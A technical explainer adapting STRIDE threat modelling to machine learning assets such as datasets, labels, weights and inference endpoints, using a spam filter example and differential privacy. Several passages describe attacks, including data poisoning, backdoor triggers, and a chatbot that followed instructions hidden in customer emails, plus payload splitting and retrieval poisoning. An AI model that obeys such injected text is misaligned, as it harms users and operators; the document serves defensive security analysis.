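# Asset-centric STRIDE for machine learning: applying the six threat categories to datasets, labels, weights and inference endpoints

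## STRIDE, machine learning pipelines and three ways to start a threat model

Threat modelling means examining a system's design, usually before anyone has attacked it, to list what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. STRIDE is a checklist for this, named after the initials of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Two Microsoft employees devised it for ordinary software in 1999. Security researchers have since adapted it to machine learning, where data, labels and the numbers that make up a trained model need protection as much as the program code does. In the asset-centric version, the analyst starts with these things, called assets, and works out how each can fail and which of the six threats follow.

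### The six categories

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote *The threats to our products* for the teams that built Windows, Exchange and Office, and Microsoft's security task force recommended its STRIDE scheme to every product team. The paper appeared in an internal company journal. Adam Shostack, who later ran threat modelling for Microsoft's development process, recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that outsiders could not read it for more than a decade. Until then, they had to rely on Microsoft's books and magazine articles.

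Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is anything, intentional or not, that might happen to the system with an undesirable effect. A vulnerability is the characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. If a program sends unencrypted passwords over a network, the threat is that a stranger logs in as the user, the vulnerability is the missing encryption, and the attack is intercepting the password and logging in with it. Counting accidents as threats matters for machine learning because a dataset can become unreliable without anyone intending harm.

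Each threat violates one property that a secure system ought to have. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a Microsoft magazine article of 2006, set out the pairs:

| Threat | Property it violates | What the property means | Example in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | People and systems are who they appear to be | A fraudster builds a web page that looks like the log-on screen and collects passwords |
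| Tampering | Integrity | Only the right people change data and code, and in appropriate ways | An intruder alters a packet as it crosses the office network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can do something and then plausibly deny it | A user deletes sensitive files on a machine that keeps no record of access |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Only the intended people can read the data | Someone publishes a company's customer list on a website |
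| Denial of service | Availability | The system is ready when needed and performs acceptably | An attacker fills a database until it accepts no new records |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Users can do only what the rules allow them | A user with a limited account gains an administrator's powers |

Microsoft's writers use "authentication" for the property that spoofing violates, while others, including Kavallieratos, Spathoulas and Katsikas (2021), use "authenticity". Their paper, *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*, applies STRIDE to the navigation systems of autonomous ships rather than to desktop software. The spoofing category has also widened. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote of spoofing a user's identity, whereas *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) also includes pretending to be a website or a Windows system file.

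The categories overlap, and the people who use them don't seem to mind. Somebody who poses as an administrator (spoofing) can then shut the system down (denial of service). Hernan and colleagues describe an imaginary sales database in which an attacker deletes one computer from the list of approved machines, so that a salesperson can no longer record sales. That could count as denial of service, but they call it tampering and tell the reader not to get hung up on the terminology. The six categories serve as prompts that make the analyst less likely to forget something.

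Not every category applies to every product. Kohnfelder and Garg exempted desktop applications from the elevation of privilege category, reasoning that the operating system usually separates ordinary users from privileged ones.

### A spam filter from first data to monitoring

Suppose a university runs its own mail service and wants to train a spam filter. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, divide such projects into requirements analysis followed by five stages: data management, model learning, model tuning, model deployment and model maintenance. The stages overlap in real projects, but their order is fairly typical.

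The staff first decide what they want from the filter, for instance how many legitimate messages it may mark as spam. Then they collect data by copying a few hundred thousand messages from the mail server into an archive. Every message needs a label, "spam" or "legitimate". Nobody at the university has time to read them all, so the staff take the labels from users' clicks on the buttons that report spam or move a message out of the junk folder. In preprocessing, a program strips out formatting, drops duplicates and turns each message into numbers, such as counts of the words in it. The staff keep some messages out of training so that they can test the model on them.

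Training produces the model. A learning algorithm goes through the labelled messages, compares the model's output with each label and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. During tuning, engineers try different hyper-parameters, which are training settings such as the size of each adjustment, and compare the results on validation data, a set of labelled messages set aside for this purpose.

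In deployment, the finished model runs on a server, where it receives each new message and returns a verdict. Practitioners call the verdict an inference and the address where other programs submit inputs an inference endpoint. Staff then monitor the filter, because spam changes from month to month, and retrain it on newer messages and button presses. The process is therefore a loop, in which everyone with a mail account has a small influence on the next version of the model.

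### The basic attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives the standard definitions of the ways an adversary can exploit such a loop. It sorts attacks partly by whether they occur during training or after deployment.

*Poisoning* means corrupting the training data, or the model itself, so that the resulting model misbehaves. In *label flipping*, a form of poisoning, the attacker changes only the labels. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam". This kind of attack needs no break-in, because the mail service offers the reporting button to all its users.

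An attacker can also poison a model with correctly labelled data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. According to NIST, the attacker sends spam padded with long runs of words that appear in legitimate mail. These messages are correctly labelled as spam, but a filter trained on them starts filtering out legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues also built a narrower attack that kept a victim from receiving particular messages.

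A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In the university's case, the attacker might slip in some messages that contain an odd phrase and are labelled "legitimate". Spam containing that phrase would then get through. The filter would perform as before on all other mail, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the backdoor. The first published attack of this type, from 2017, added a small patch to images.

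In *evasion*, the attacker alters the input to a deployed model, but not the model itself, until the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated attachments. The spammer added an invisible one, filled with the names of reputable websites, to make the message look legitimate to the filter. In much of the academic literature, researchers compute such alterations by mathematical optimization, but attackers often use simpler methods. NIST cites a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by fairly simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring an image.

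In *model extraction*, an attacker steals a model by sending inputs to the deployed version and using the answers to recover details of its design or weights, sometimes well enough to build a working copy. A copy can also help an attacker evade the original. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training an imitation of its model and applying what they learned from it to the real system. *Membership inference* also works through queries, but the attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training set. At the university, that record might be a student's message to the counselling service.

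### Assets, known attacks or diagram elements

An analyst who knows the six threat categories and half a dozen attacks still has to choose where to begin. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), Shostack distinguishes asset-centric, attacker-centric and software-centric threat modelling. In a magazine column from the same year, he illustrates the difference with a homeowner, who can think about the jewellery and family photographs, about burglars, or about where the fences and windows are.

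Asset-centric analysis starts from what must be protected. The university would list assets such as the labelled archive and the file of weights, and ask how somebody might compromise each one. For the archive, it would ask who can read it, who can change a label in it, and what happens if it vanishes on the day of retraining. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, Shostack wants the word "asset" kept for things that an attacker would like to read, tamper with or deny to their owner. He writes "That way lies madness" about the habit of counting any component in the diagram, such as a web server, as an asset.

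Attack-centric analysis starts from a catalogue of known attacks, and the analyst checks which of them could work against the system. One such catalogue is ATLAS, in which the US research organisation MITRE collects tactics and techniques against AI systems from real incidents, red-team exercises and academic papers. For label flipping, the university's analyst would ask whether outsiders can supply labels, and would find that anyone with a mail account can. Shostack's attacker-centric approach differs slightly because it starts with who might want the assets and what those people can do. An analyst can use a catalogue of techniques without considering who the attackers might be, and can consider the attackers without using a catalogue.

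Element-centric analysis starts from the parts of a data flow diagram, a drawing of the system that uses four kinds of symbol. Boxes stand for people and systems outside the designers' control, circles for running programs, parallel lines for stored data, and arrows for data on the move. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, the places where data passes between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. Microsoft's routine, which Shostack calls "STRIDE per element", gives every kind of symbol a fixed set of threats:

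- Outside parties: spoofing and repudiation.
- Programs: all six threats.
- Stored data and data flows: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Stored logs get repudiation as well, because an attacker may want to erase the evidence.

A simple diagram of the spam filter might show two outside parties (senders and users), two programs (the mail server and the training program), two stores (the archive and the weights file) and seven flows between them. Going through it element by element gives 4 + 12 + 6 + 21 = 43 threats to consider, before adding any specific to machine learning. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard at Microsoft derived the fixed sets from an unpublished analysis of past security flaws. Shostack doesn't claim that the sets hold everywhere, and he expects other organisations to extend or replace them.

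Microsoft applied STRIDE to diagrams, but the six categories don't require one. In *STRIDE-AI*, Lara Mauri of the University of Milan and Ernesto Damiani of Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi applied them to assets instead. They presented the method at an IEEE conference on cyber security in 2021 and published a longer version in a journal the next year. They kept the six threats, redefined the corresponding security properties for machine learning, and borrowed an engineering procedure for listing the ways each asset can fail. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had already named STRIDE as a promising starting point for AI.

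Mauri and Damiani wrote for security practitioners who have to deal with machine learning systems, rather than for machine learning experts. They argued that the research literature already described many ingenious attacks on models, but that a security analyst could read it and still be confused about exactly what to do.

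## What counts as a machine learning asset

An analyst using STRIDE-AI starts from a list of assets, so anything missing from the list is not analyzed. The published lists differ a good deal in what they include and how finely they divide it.

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) defines an asset as anything that has value to a person or organisation and therefore requires protection. Some things have value only because they protect something else. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) gives the example of encrypted personal records. The records are valuable in themselves, but the key that decrypts them is worthless without them, and a thief needs both. If the university encrypted its mail archive and the analyst listed only the archive, encryption might seem to be enough protection. If the analyst also listed the key, they would have to ask who can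 read it, since it may be in a configuration file that every administrator can open.

An asset can be valuable in both ways. The archive contains private messages, which matter whether or not anyone trains a model on them, and it also determines how the next spam filter behaves. Validation results, which record how well a model performs and where it fails, may not interest a thief for their own sake, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that these results can guide later attacks. A spammer, for example, could use them to learn which kinds of spam the filter misses.

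What counts as an asset also depends on whom it is valuable to. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini models, starts from a private individual who uses an assistant to read email, schedule meetings and control home appliances. It counts as an asset anything valuable to that person's safety, security or privacy. Such a list might include a boiler that the assistant controls, but would probably not include Gemini's weights. Most of the other lists start from the organisation that builds or runs the system.

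### The ENISA, STRIDE-AI and Intel lists

ENISA describes 72 assets in six categories: 10 kinds of data, 11 entries for models, 8 actors, 13 processes, 16 tools and 14 artefacts. The artefacts include requirements documents, database schemas and access control lists, which record who may read or change which files. The list is broad enough to include cloud providers, data scientists, processors and the business model.

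Some entries fit the definition poorly. "Model performance", which ENISA defines as accuracy and speed, is a property of a model, not a separate thing that someone could steal or alter. Listing actors as assets is also awkward. For the threat of developers deliberately exposing data and models, ENISA lists the affected asset as "Actors", which names the people who cause the harm instead of the data and models they expose. ENISA calls the mapping of assets an ongoing task that will need time to mature.

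Mauri and Damiani use the same six categories and define some assets, such as validation data, in nearly the same words. They work through only three of the categories, which they chose for illustration, and 18 assets:

- **Data (8):** requirements, raw data, pre-processed data, labelled data, validation data, augmented data (training data extended with altered or generated examples), held-out test cases and inferences.
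- **Models (6):** pre-processing algorithms, hyper-parameters, learning algorithms, model parameters, trained models and deployed models.
- **Artefacts (4):** model architecture, hardware design, data and metadata schemas, and learned data indexes, which are small models that predict where a record is stored.

Inferences are a useful addition because ENISA has no entry for a model's outputs. But people, processes and tools get no analysis of their own. At the university, that leaves out the staff who run the training and the software library that does the calculations.

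Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel reduce the list to eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details or explanations of outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, and the results of doing so. Each type has components. For example, a dataset consists of raw data, encoded data, labels and metadata such as each record's date and origin.

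The components are also assets, and an analyst can examine each separately. But the Intel researchers describe attacks only in terms of the eight types. Components vary from product to product, whereas a description such as "the attacker must add something to the training dataset" applies to any product that has a training dataset. The drawback is that someone must work out what the dataset consists of in each system.

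One of the eight types, validation and monitoring criteria, is poorly specified. The paper lists the same five components for it as for inputs, word for word, which looks like an editing mistake. Later sections give better examples, including data quality thresholds and rules for stopping training early.

An analyst who considered all six STRIDE threats for every entry would face 432 combinations with ENISA's list, 108 with Mauri and Damiani's and 48 with Intel's. But the shortest list also leaves the most for the analyst to fill in, as the Intel researchers' own examples show. For an AI agent that writes and compiles Rust programs, they list the credentials for a private software registry and the environment in which the agent runs commands, neither of which belongs to any of the eight types. This gap matters less if teams add the eight types to an existing security analysis, as the researchers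 intend, because that analysis ought to cover credentials already. A team that used the eight types alone would miss them.

The table shows where the three inventories put some hard-to-classify items. The last four come from systems built on large language models.

| Item | ENISA | Mauri and Damiani | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Part of a labelled dataset; labelling is also a process | Part of labelled data | Component of a dataset |
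| Pre-processing code | Model entry, process and software library | Model asset | A process that acts on assets; its settings are hyperparameters |
| Weights | Spread over five model entries | Spread over three model entries | Component of model parameters |
| Inference endpoint | No entry | No entry; "deployed model" comes closest | No entry; inputs and outputs are assets |
| System prompt | No entry | No entry | Component of inputs |
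| Retrieval store | No entry; data indexes come closest | No entry | A dataset; the retrieved text is a component of inputs |
| Adapter | No entry | No entry | No entry, but fits model parameters |
| Tool description | No entry | No entry | Component of inputs |

### Labels and feature pipelines

All three inventories treat labels as part of a dataset, which makes sense when one team collects and labels the data in a single operation. At the university, however, senders supply the messages and users supply the labels by clicking. The spammers who reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam" changed labels without altering a message. In the attack on SpamBayes, the attacker wrote the messages, and the labels were correct. If the analyst lists only "dataset", both attacks fall under the same threat, that outsiders can affect the dataset, although the first calls for checks on who labels messages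 and the second for checks on the incoming messages themselves.

In Mauri and Damiani's case study of solar power plants, devices sign the measurements cryptographically, but the company adds the labels afterwards, so the signatures don't protect them. Labels should therefore be listed as a separate asset when different people supply them, or when they enter the system at a different point from the data. Otherwise, listing labels and data together loses little.

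A feature pipeline, the code that turns raw data into numbers a model can use, is harder to classify. ENISA lists the pre-processed data, the pre-processing algorithms, the pre-processing activity and the libraries that contain the code separately. Mauri and Damiani keep only the data and the algorithms, and class the algorithms as model assets even though this code runs before there is a model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat pre-processing as a process and ask what an intruder who took it over could do to the data passing through.

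The spam filter needs at least two entries in the asset list. Its preprocessing code runs once to prepare the training data and again whenever a new message arrives. If someone changed only the copy on the mail server, the filter would give different verdicts even though the training data and weights were untouched. An analyst who listed only data and weights would have no reason to check that copy.

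The pipeline also produces data that it needs later. Suppose the program picks the 10,000 words in the archive that are most useful for recognising spam. This word list comes from the data, much as the weights do, and the mail server must use the same list. Anyone who reorders it will scramble the model's input. So the pipeline is both code and data, and the data is easy to overlook because it looks like a setting.

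Some failures don't belong to either part. Mauri and Damiani warn about data leakage, in which engineers pre-process all their data before setting some aside for testing. If the program picked its 10,000 words using the test messages as well, the filter would do better in the test than on new mail. The code may be correct and the files undamaged, but the steps happened in the wrong order. Mauri and Damiani record this as a failure of pre-processed data, but it seems to fit better under ENISA's category of processes, which they left out of their analysis.

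### Weights, trained models and deployed models

In ENISA's list, "model parameters" are internal variables whose values can be estimated from data, and "training parameters" are quantities that the learning process adjusts. For a neural network, both mean the weights. The list also has entries for "model", "trained models" and "tuned model", so the university would have trouble deciding which of the five entries covers its file.

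Mauri and Damiani reduce the list to three model assets. Model parameters are the values computed during training, a trained model is one whose parameters have been adjusted to minimise error, and a deployed model has stable parameters and accepts inputs from users. The distinction matters because they give each asset a different property profile, which is the subset of the six security properties it must have. Parameters need confidentiality, availability and authorization. A trained model needs integrity and availability, and a deployed model needs all six properties.

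Suppose the university has one file of weights on disk that it hasn't yet deployed. If the analyst calls the file a trained model, the profile requires protection against tampering but not copying, and if the analyst calls it model parameters, the profile requires the reverse. The file needs both protections, so it makes sense to enter it under both headings and combine the profiles.

It is still useful to distinguish the stages of a model's life, because the training program has to write to the weights while the mail server only needs to read them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use a single asset type and note the access each stage requires, which is write access to the parameters in training and read access in deployment. The analyst can then ask why a program on the mail server has permission to overwrite the file, without deciding whether the file has become a different asset.

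*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists both checkpoint weights, which are saved during training, and versions converted to run faster on particular hardware. Someone could tamper with the converted version while the original still passed every check, so each copy in use needs its own protection.

Merging the weights with everything else about the model would make the asset list too coarse. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett et al., 2021) surveys the usual assumptions about what attackers know. An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features, the architecture and the learning algorithm, but not the training data or the weights, while an attacker with perfect knowledge knows all of them. With a single entry called "model", an analyst couldn't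 record whether an attacker who knows the architecture also has the weights.

### Inference endpoints

Shostack objected to counting any component, such as a web server, as an asset, and an inference endpoint is close to being a web server. One could reasonably list the inputs, outputs and weights as the assets and treat the endpoint as the place where they come together. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do roughly this.

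Foundjem and colleagues count inference interfaces as assets. They place them in a category called "execution surface", along with hosted notebooks and entries in model registries, the catalogues from which an organisation deploys its models. This category helps them specify what each kind of attacker can reach. A member of the public can reach only the execution surface, while an insider with access to the whole pipeline can reach everything.

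The endpoint also passes the test of value. If an attacker floods the university's filter with requests, the weights and the archive remain intact and secret, but the university loses a working service and nobody gets a verdict on their mail. Query limits, access keys and logs also belong to that service, not to the weights file.

Mauri and Damiani's "deployed model" covers most of this, since they define it by what users can do with it. If it is read as a running service, it no longer duplicates the other two entries for weights. But their list of 18 assets still has no entry for inputs, such as a new message that arrives for classification, even though this is what an attacker alters in evasion. They deal with evasion under the deployed model, which doesn't prompt the analyst to ask where the messages come from.

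### Prompts, retrieval stores, adapters and tools

Systems built on large language models have parts that are missing from the older inventories. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the builder places before the user's request. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that a program searches for passages to add to the prompt. It is often kept in a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that specialises a model for a task. A tool description specifies what another program does and how the model can call it.

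One research group at Polytechnique Montréal has expanded its list of machine learning assets since 2022. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) lists access keys, datasets, models, source code, libraries and interfaces to models offered as a service. A 2025 paper by Foundjem and colleagues, including Tidjon and Khomh, repeats that list and adds a table with newer items. These include adapters and logs of people's preferred answers, which developers use to train language models further.

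Foundjem and colleagues classify adapters as data and checkpoint weights as model artefacts. The split is odd because both are weights and change what the model does. If a company assigned its data to one team and its models to another, it might have nobody testing adapters for backdoors.

An adapter can include more than weights. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) packages each adapter as a tool with three parts: the weights, a description of the subject it covers, and a prompt template. A base model reads the user's query and picks the most suitable adapter. On Intel's list, the weights would count as model parameters and the other two parts as inputs. An attacker who could rewrite the description might send queries to the wrong adapter without changing the weights. The analyst needs to list the parts separately but also record that they belong together, because the system builds its register of tools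 directly from the adapters' metadata.

A retrieval store raises a similar problem, since it is both a collection of documents and a service that answers searches. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on language-model agents, considers an attacker who poisons a vector database while the system is under development, and one who later compromises a database service so that it returns poisoned results. Checking the documents would help against the first attack but might not reveal the second. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make another useful distinction, between the store, which is a dataset, and the passages the program retrieves from it, which become part of the input.

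### Too coarse and too fine

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a chatbot that read customers' emails and answered questions about a fictional company's products. Their framework is also called STRIDE-AI, but it is separate from Mauri and Damiani's. It divides a system into five layers, each representing a class of assets: user interface, application, model, infrastructure and data sources.

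The weak point was the context window, the text the model processes when it answers. The program inserted customers' emails there, and the model followed instructions hidden in them. None of the five layers includes the context window or the emails as an asset. An email comes from an external source, passes through storage and reaches the model through the application, so it could arguably belong to three layers. The assessors found the problem without help from the list of layers.

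Intel's list comes closer, but it still puts system prompts and retrieved text into a single component called "prompt augmentations". A company writes its own system prompt, but anyone can write an email that its model reads. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz based part of their remedy on this difference, wrapping each email in tags so that the model would treat it as a customer's text and not as an instruction. An analyst who lists system prompts and retrieved text as one entry would have no place to record who wrote each.

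The asset list needs an entry for the assembled prompt as well as entries for the parts that different people write, because dividing the input further doesn't always help. In payload splitting, an attacker spreads an instruction over several fragments of an otherwise harmless email. The fragments form a command only when the program joins them in the context window, so an analyst who examined each one as a separate asset could approve them all.

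## Redefining the six security properties for machine learning

Once the assets are listed, Mauri and Damiani define what it means for them to be secure by redefining the six properties that STRIDE threats violate. They call these properties (confidentiality, integrity, authenticity, availability, authorization and non-repudiation) the CIA3-R hexagon. Microsoft's earlier STRIDE-based guidance on AI threats sorted failures into intentional and unintentional ones but didn't define the properties.

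| Property | Mauri and Damiani's definition | Main change from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | A model's output verifiably comes from that model | Concerns the origin of outputs, not the identity of users |
| Integrity | Unauthorized third parties cannot change or add to information that the model uses or generates at any stage | Covers everything from raw data to verdicts, but no longer requires changes to be appropriate |
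| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output | Concerns outputs, not users' actions |
| Confidentiality | Running the model exposes nothing except its input and output | Concerns what people learn by using the model, not only who can read stored data |
| Availability | Given an input, the model computes a useful output, clearly distinguishable from random noise | Concerns the quality of the answer, not only whether the service is up |
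| Authorization | Only authorized parties can submit inputs and receive the corresponding outputs | Concerns access to the model, not to resources in general |

Five of the six definitions concern a model that is already running, and only integrity extends to the rest of the life cycle. This is odd for an asset-centric method, because most of the 18 assets are datasets, algorithms, settings and designs. The analyst has to read the other five definitions more broadly than they are written to apply them to these assets.

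Authenticity and non-repudiation are now nearly the same, but a verdict can be authentic and still be deniable. Suppose the university's spam filter and its mail server share a secret key, and the filter uses the key to attach a code to each verdict. The mail server can check the code and be sure that the verdict came from the filter. But the mail server could have used the same key to make up the verdict itself, so the staff responsible for the filter could deny that it came from them. A digital signature, made with a key that only the filter holds, would provide both properties.

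The new definition of non-repudiation covers only a model's outputs, so it also leaves out what users do. In the ordinary sense, a user who reports hundreds of spam messages as legitimate shouldn't be able to deny it later. Mauri and Damiani seem to have kept the ordinary sense in mind, because in their 2021 case study they also require non-repudiation of input data and model parameters.

### Useful outputs

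Hernan and colleagues considered a system available if it was ready when needed and performed acceptably. Mauri and Damiani add that a model's outputs should reflect its intended purpose and that the boundary it has learned, such as that between spam and legitimate mail, should be essentially correct. A service that answers every request promptly but uselessly does not meet this definition of availability. After the poisoning attack on SpamBayes, for example, the filter kept running but was no longer worth using. Poisoning can therefore count as denial of service even though nobody has overloaded or shut down a server.

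Being distinguishable from noise is a much easier condition to meet than being useful. Suppose the university tests its filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and it gets 60% right. Random guessing would get about 50% right, with a standard error of half a percentage point, so the filter is 20 standard errors better than chance, but nobody would want to use a filter that misclassifies 40% of messages. A filter that marked every message as legitimate would also look nothing like random noise, yet it would catch no spam. The definition therefore depends mostly on the word "useful", which an analyst can apply only if the project's requirements state how many errors are acceptable.

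The definition doesn't include timeliness. Lecture slides from Duke University, quoting a standard textbook, define availability as "timely and reliable" access to information. A spam verdict that arrives a day late, for example, is of little use. Mauri and Damiani do want the software library used for training or inference to finish within its deadline, and they describe an attacker who slows a model down until its predictions are out of date. It makes sense to treat timeliness as part of usefulness.

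A backdoor in a mail filter can leave availability intact, because the filter's decision boundary is still essentially correct for mail without the trigger. The analyst therefore has to identify this attack as an integrity violation.

### Confidentiality of the training set

Mauri and Damiani give two definitions of confidentiality. The one in the table requires that running a model expose nothing except the input and output, but the output may itself reveal a secret. Dwork (2006) makes a similar point in *Differential Privacy* about secure function evaluation, a branch of cryptography where several parties compute a result without showing each other their data. This technique hides everything except the result, so it doesn't protect against what the result reveals.

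The second definition covers what a model's outputs reveal about its training set. Let *F* be a model trained on a labelled training set *f*, and let *F′* be a model trained on the same set with one entry *e* replaced by a random one. The training set is confidential if an observer of *F* running can infer the same information about *e* as an observer of *F′*. Because *F′* was trained without *e*, its observer can infer only what the other entries reveal about *e*. Mauri and Damiani apply the same definition to validation data and augmented data.

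They illustrate a failure with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training set and gives each new item the label of the most similar stored item. Suppose the university describes each message by one number, the percentage of its words in capital letters, and has four labelled messages:

| Message | Words in capitals | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Legitimate |
| B | 20% | Legitimate |
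| C | 60% | Spam |
| D | 80% | Spam |

The verdict changes from legitimate to spam at 40%, halfway between B and C. Suppose an observer knows A, B and D but not C, and finds by submitting test messages that the verdict changes at 40%. Without C it would change at 50%, halfway between B and D, so C must be spam. Its value *x* must satisfy (20 + *x*)/2 = 40, which gives *x* = 60, so the observer has recovered both C's value and its label exactly.

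If the university replaces C with a random entry, such as a legitimate message with 30% capitals, the verdict changes at 55% capitals. The observer can work out the new entry but learns nothing about C. A single test message with 45% capitals is enough to tell the two models apart, because *F* classifies it as spam and *F′* as legitimate.

Mauri and Damiani write that a nearest-neighbour model fully discloses its training set to the external service that runs it. This is true for anyone who has the program, because it contains all four messages. Someone who can only submit messages learns less. If A had 5% capitals instead of 10%, every verdict would be the same. They could rule out some possibilities for A, such as a legitimate message with 30% capitals, which would have moved the boundary to 45%, but they couldn't determine A's exact percentage. The claim therefore depends on whether "observing"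 a model means querying it or opening its files.

### Why exact equality is too strict

If "the same information" means exactly the same, no useful model can meet the definition. Training usually involves randomness, for instance in the order in which the algorithm processes the messages. Let *M*(*f*) be the probability distribution over the models that training on *f* can produce. Exact confidentiality would mean that replacing any one entry leaves *M*(*f*) unchanged.

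Start with the university's archive, which has entries *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, and choose any other collection of the same size, such as cookery recipes with random labels, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ. Then replace the messages one at a time:

*M*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ) = *M*(*g*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ) = *M*(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *e*ₙ) = … = *M*(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)

Each equality follows from the definition because only one entry changes at a time. Training on recipes therefore produces the same distribution of filters as training on the mail archive, so the filter can't have learned anything from the mail.

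Averaging over all the random entries that might replace *e* doesn't avoid the problem. The average can't depend on *e*, because *e* is no longer in the training set. If *M*(*f*) must always equal that average, it can't depend on *e* either, and the same reasoning applies.

The argument assumes that the rule holds for every intermediate mixture of mail and recipes, whereas Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality as a property of one particular training set. The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* presents a version of this argument for databases and treats privacy as a property of the process that handles the data, not of a particular dataset or result. For machine learning, that means the training procedure has to protect whatever data it receives.

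In 2021, Mauri and Damiani called their definition an "achievable goal" and cited Dwork's 2006 paper, which proved that a different goal was unachievable. That goal, which the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977, was that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Suppose somebody knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives the average height then reveals Gross's height, even if Gross isn't in it. Mauri and Damiani's definition avoids this problem because it compares two models, rather than comparing a model with having no model. Gross's height would be equally easy to infer from either model. However, the definition doesn't set a numerical limit on how much the two models may differ.

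### Differential privacy

Dwork's solution, differential privacy, supplies that number as a parameter called epsilon (ε). A training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets *f* and *f′* that differ in one entry and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*f*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*f′*) ∈ *S*].

With ε = 0, the probabilities must be equal and the model is useless. With ε = 1.1, e^ε is about 3, so replacing one message in the archive with another can make any result at most about three times as likely.

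Suppose an observer knows every message in the archive except one and suspects that the missing one is a particular student's message to the counselling service. The alternative is some other specific message. By Bayes' rule, seeing the trained model can multiply the odds that the suspicion is right by at most e^ε. An initial suspicion of 50% means odds of 1:1. With ε = 1.1, these become at most 3:1, or 75%. The same calculation for other values gives:

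| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 10% suspicion rises to at most | A 50% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 11% | 52% |
| 1.1 | × 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 45% | 88% |
| 5 | × 148 | 94% | 99% |

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) comes closer to Mauri and Damiani's wording. It compares what an observer believes after seeing the real result with what they would believe if one person's data had been replaced. ε-differential privacy limits the difference between these beliefs, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, to e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1.

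Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, can provide such a guarantee. The university could flip a coin for each label before training. On heads it keeps the label, and on tails it flips again to choose "spam" or "legitimate" at random. A spam label then remains "spam" with probability 75%, while a legitimate one becomes "spam" with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1. This protects only the label, not the text of the message. With enough messages the filter can still learn, because the random errors tend to cancel out.

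The definition limits a ratio of probabilities because a small difference between probabilities doesn't guarantee privacy. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues consider a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full. With an archive of 100,000 messages, replacing one message changes the result only once in 100,000 times, but the procedure always exposes somebody's message. Differential privacy rules it out because the probability of publishing the student's message is 1 in 100,000 if it is in the archive and zero if it isn't, and no finite ε allows that ratio.

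There may be little to gain from requiring the training set to be confidential only for typical data, a weaker standard that Mauri and Damiani's "random entry" might suggest. *Differential privacy from axioms* (2025) proves that any reasonable privacy measure whose guarantees hold up well over repeated analyses is equivalent to the worst-case definition, up to polynomial factors in the amount of data needed.

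### How much privacy costs

A very small ε brings back the problem of exact equality. If two training sets differ in *c* entries, the limit on the ratio becomes e^(cε). Suppose the university has 300,000 messages and sets ε to 1/30,000,000. Even if it replaced the whole archive with recipes, cε would be 0.01, and the probability of any result could change by only about 1%. Dwork and colleagues use this reasoning to show that useful results require some leakage, and they leave the choice of ε to policy.

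*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google researchers trained from scratch with differential privacy. During training, they limited how much each example could adjust the model and added random noise. They achieved ε ≤ 2, with an additive term δ of about one in nine billion. They then prompted the model with 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models had memorized some text.

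The privacy protection considerably reduced VaultGemma's performance. It scored 11% on a quiz benchmark, compared with 40% for an ordinary Gemma model of similar size. The researchers judged it to be as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

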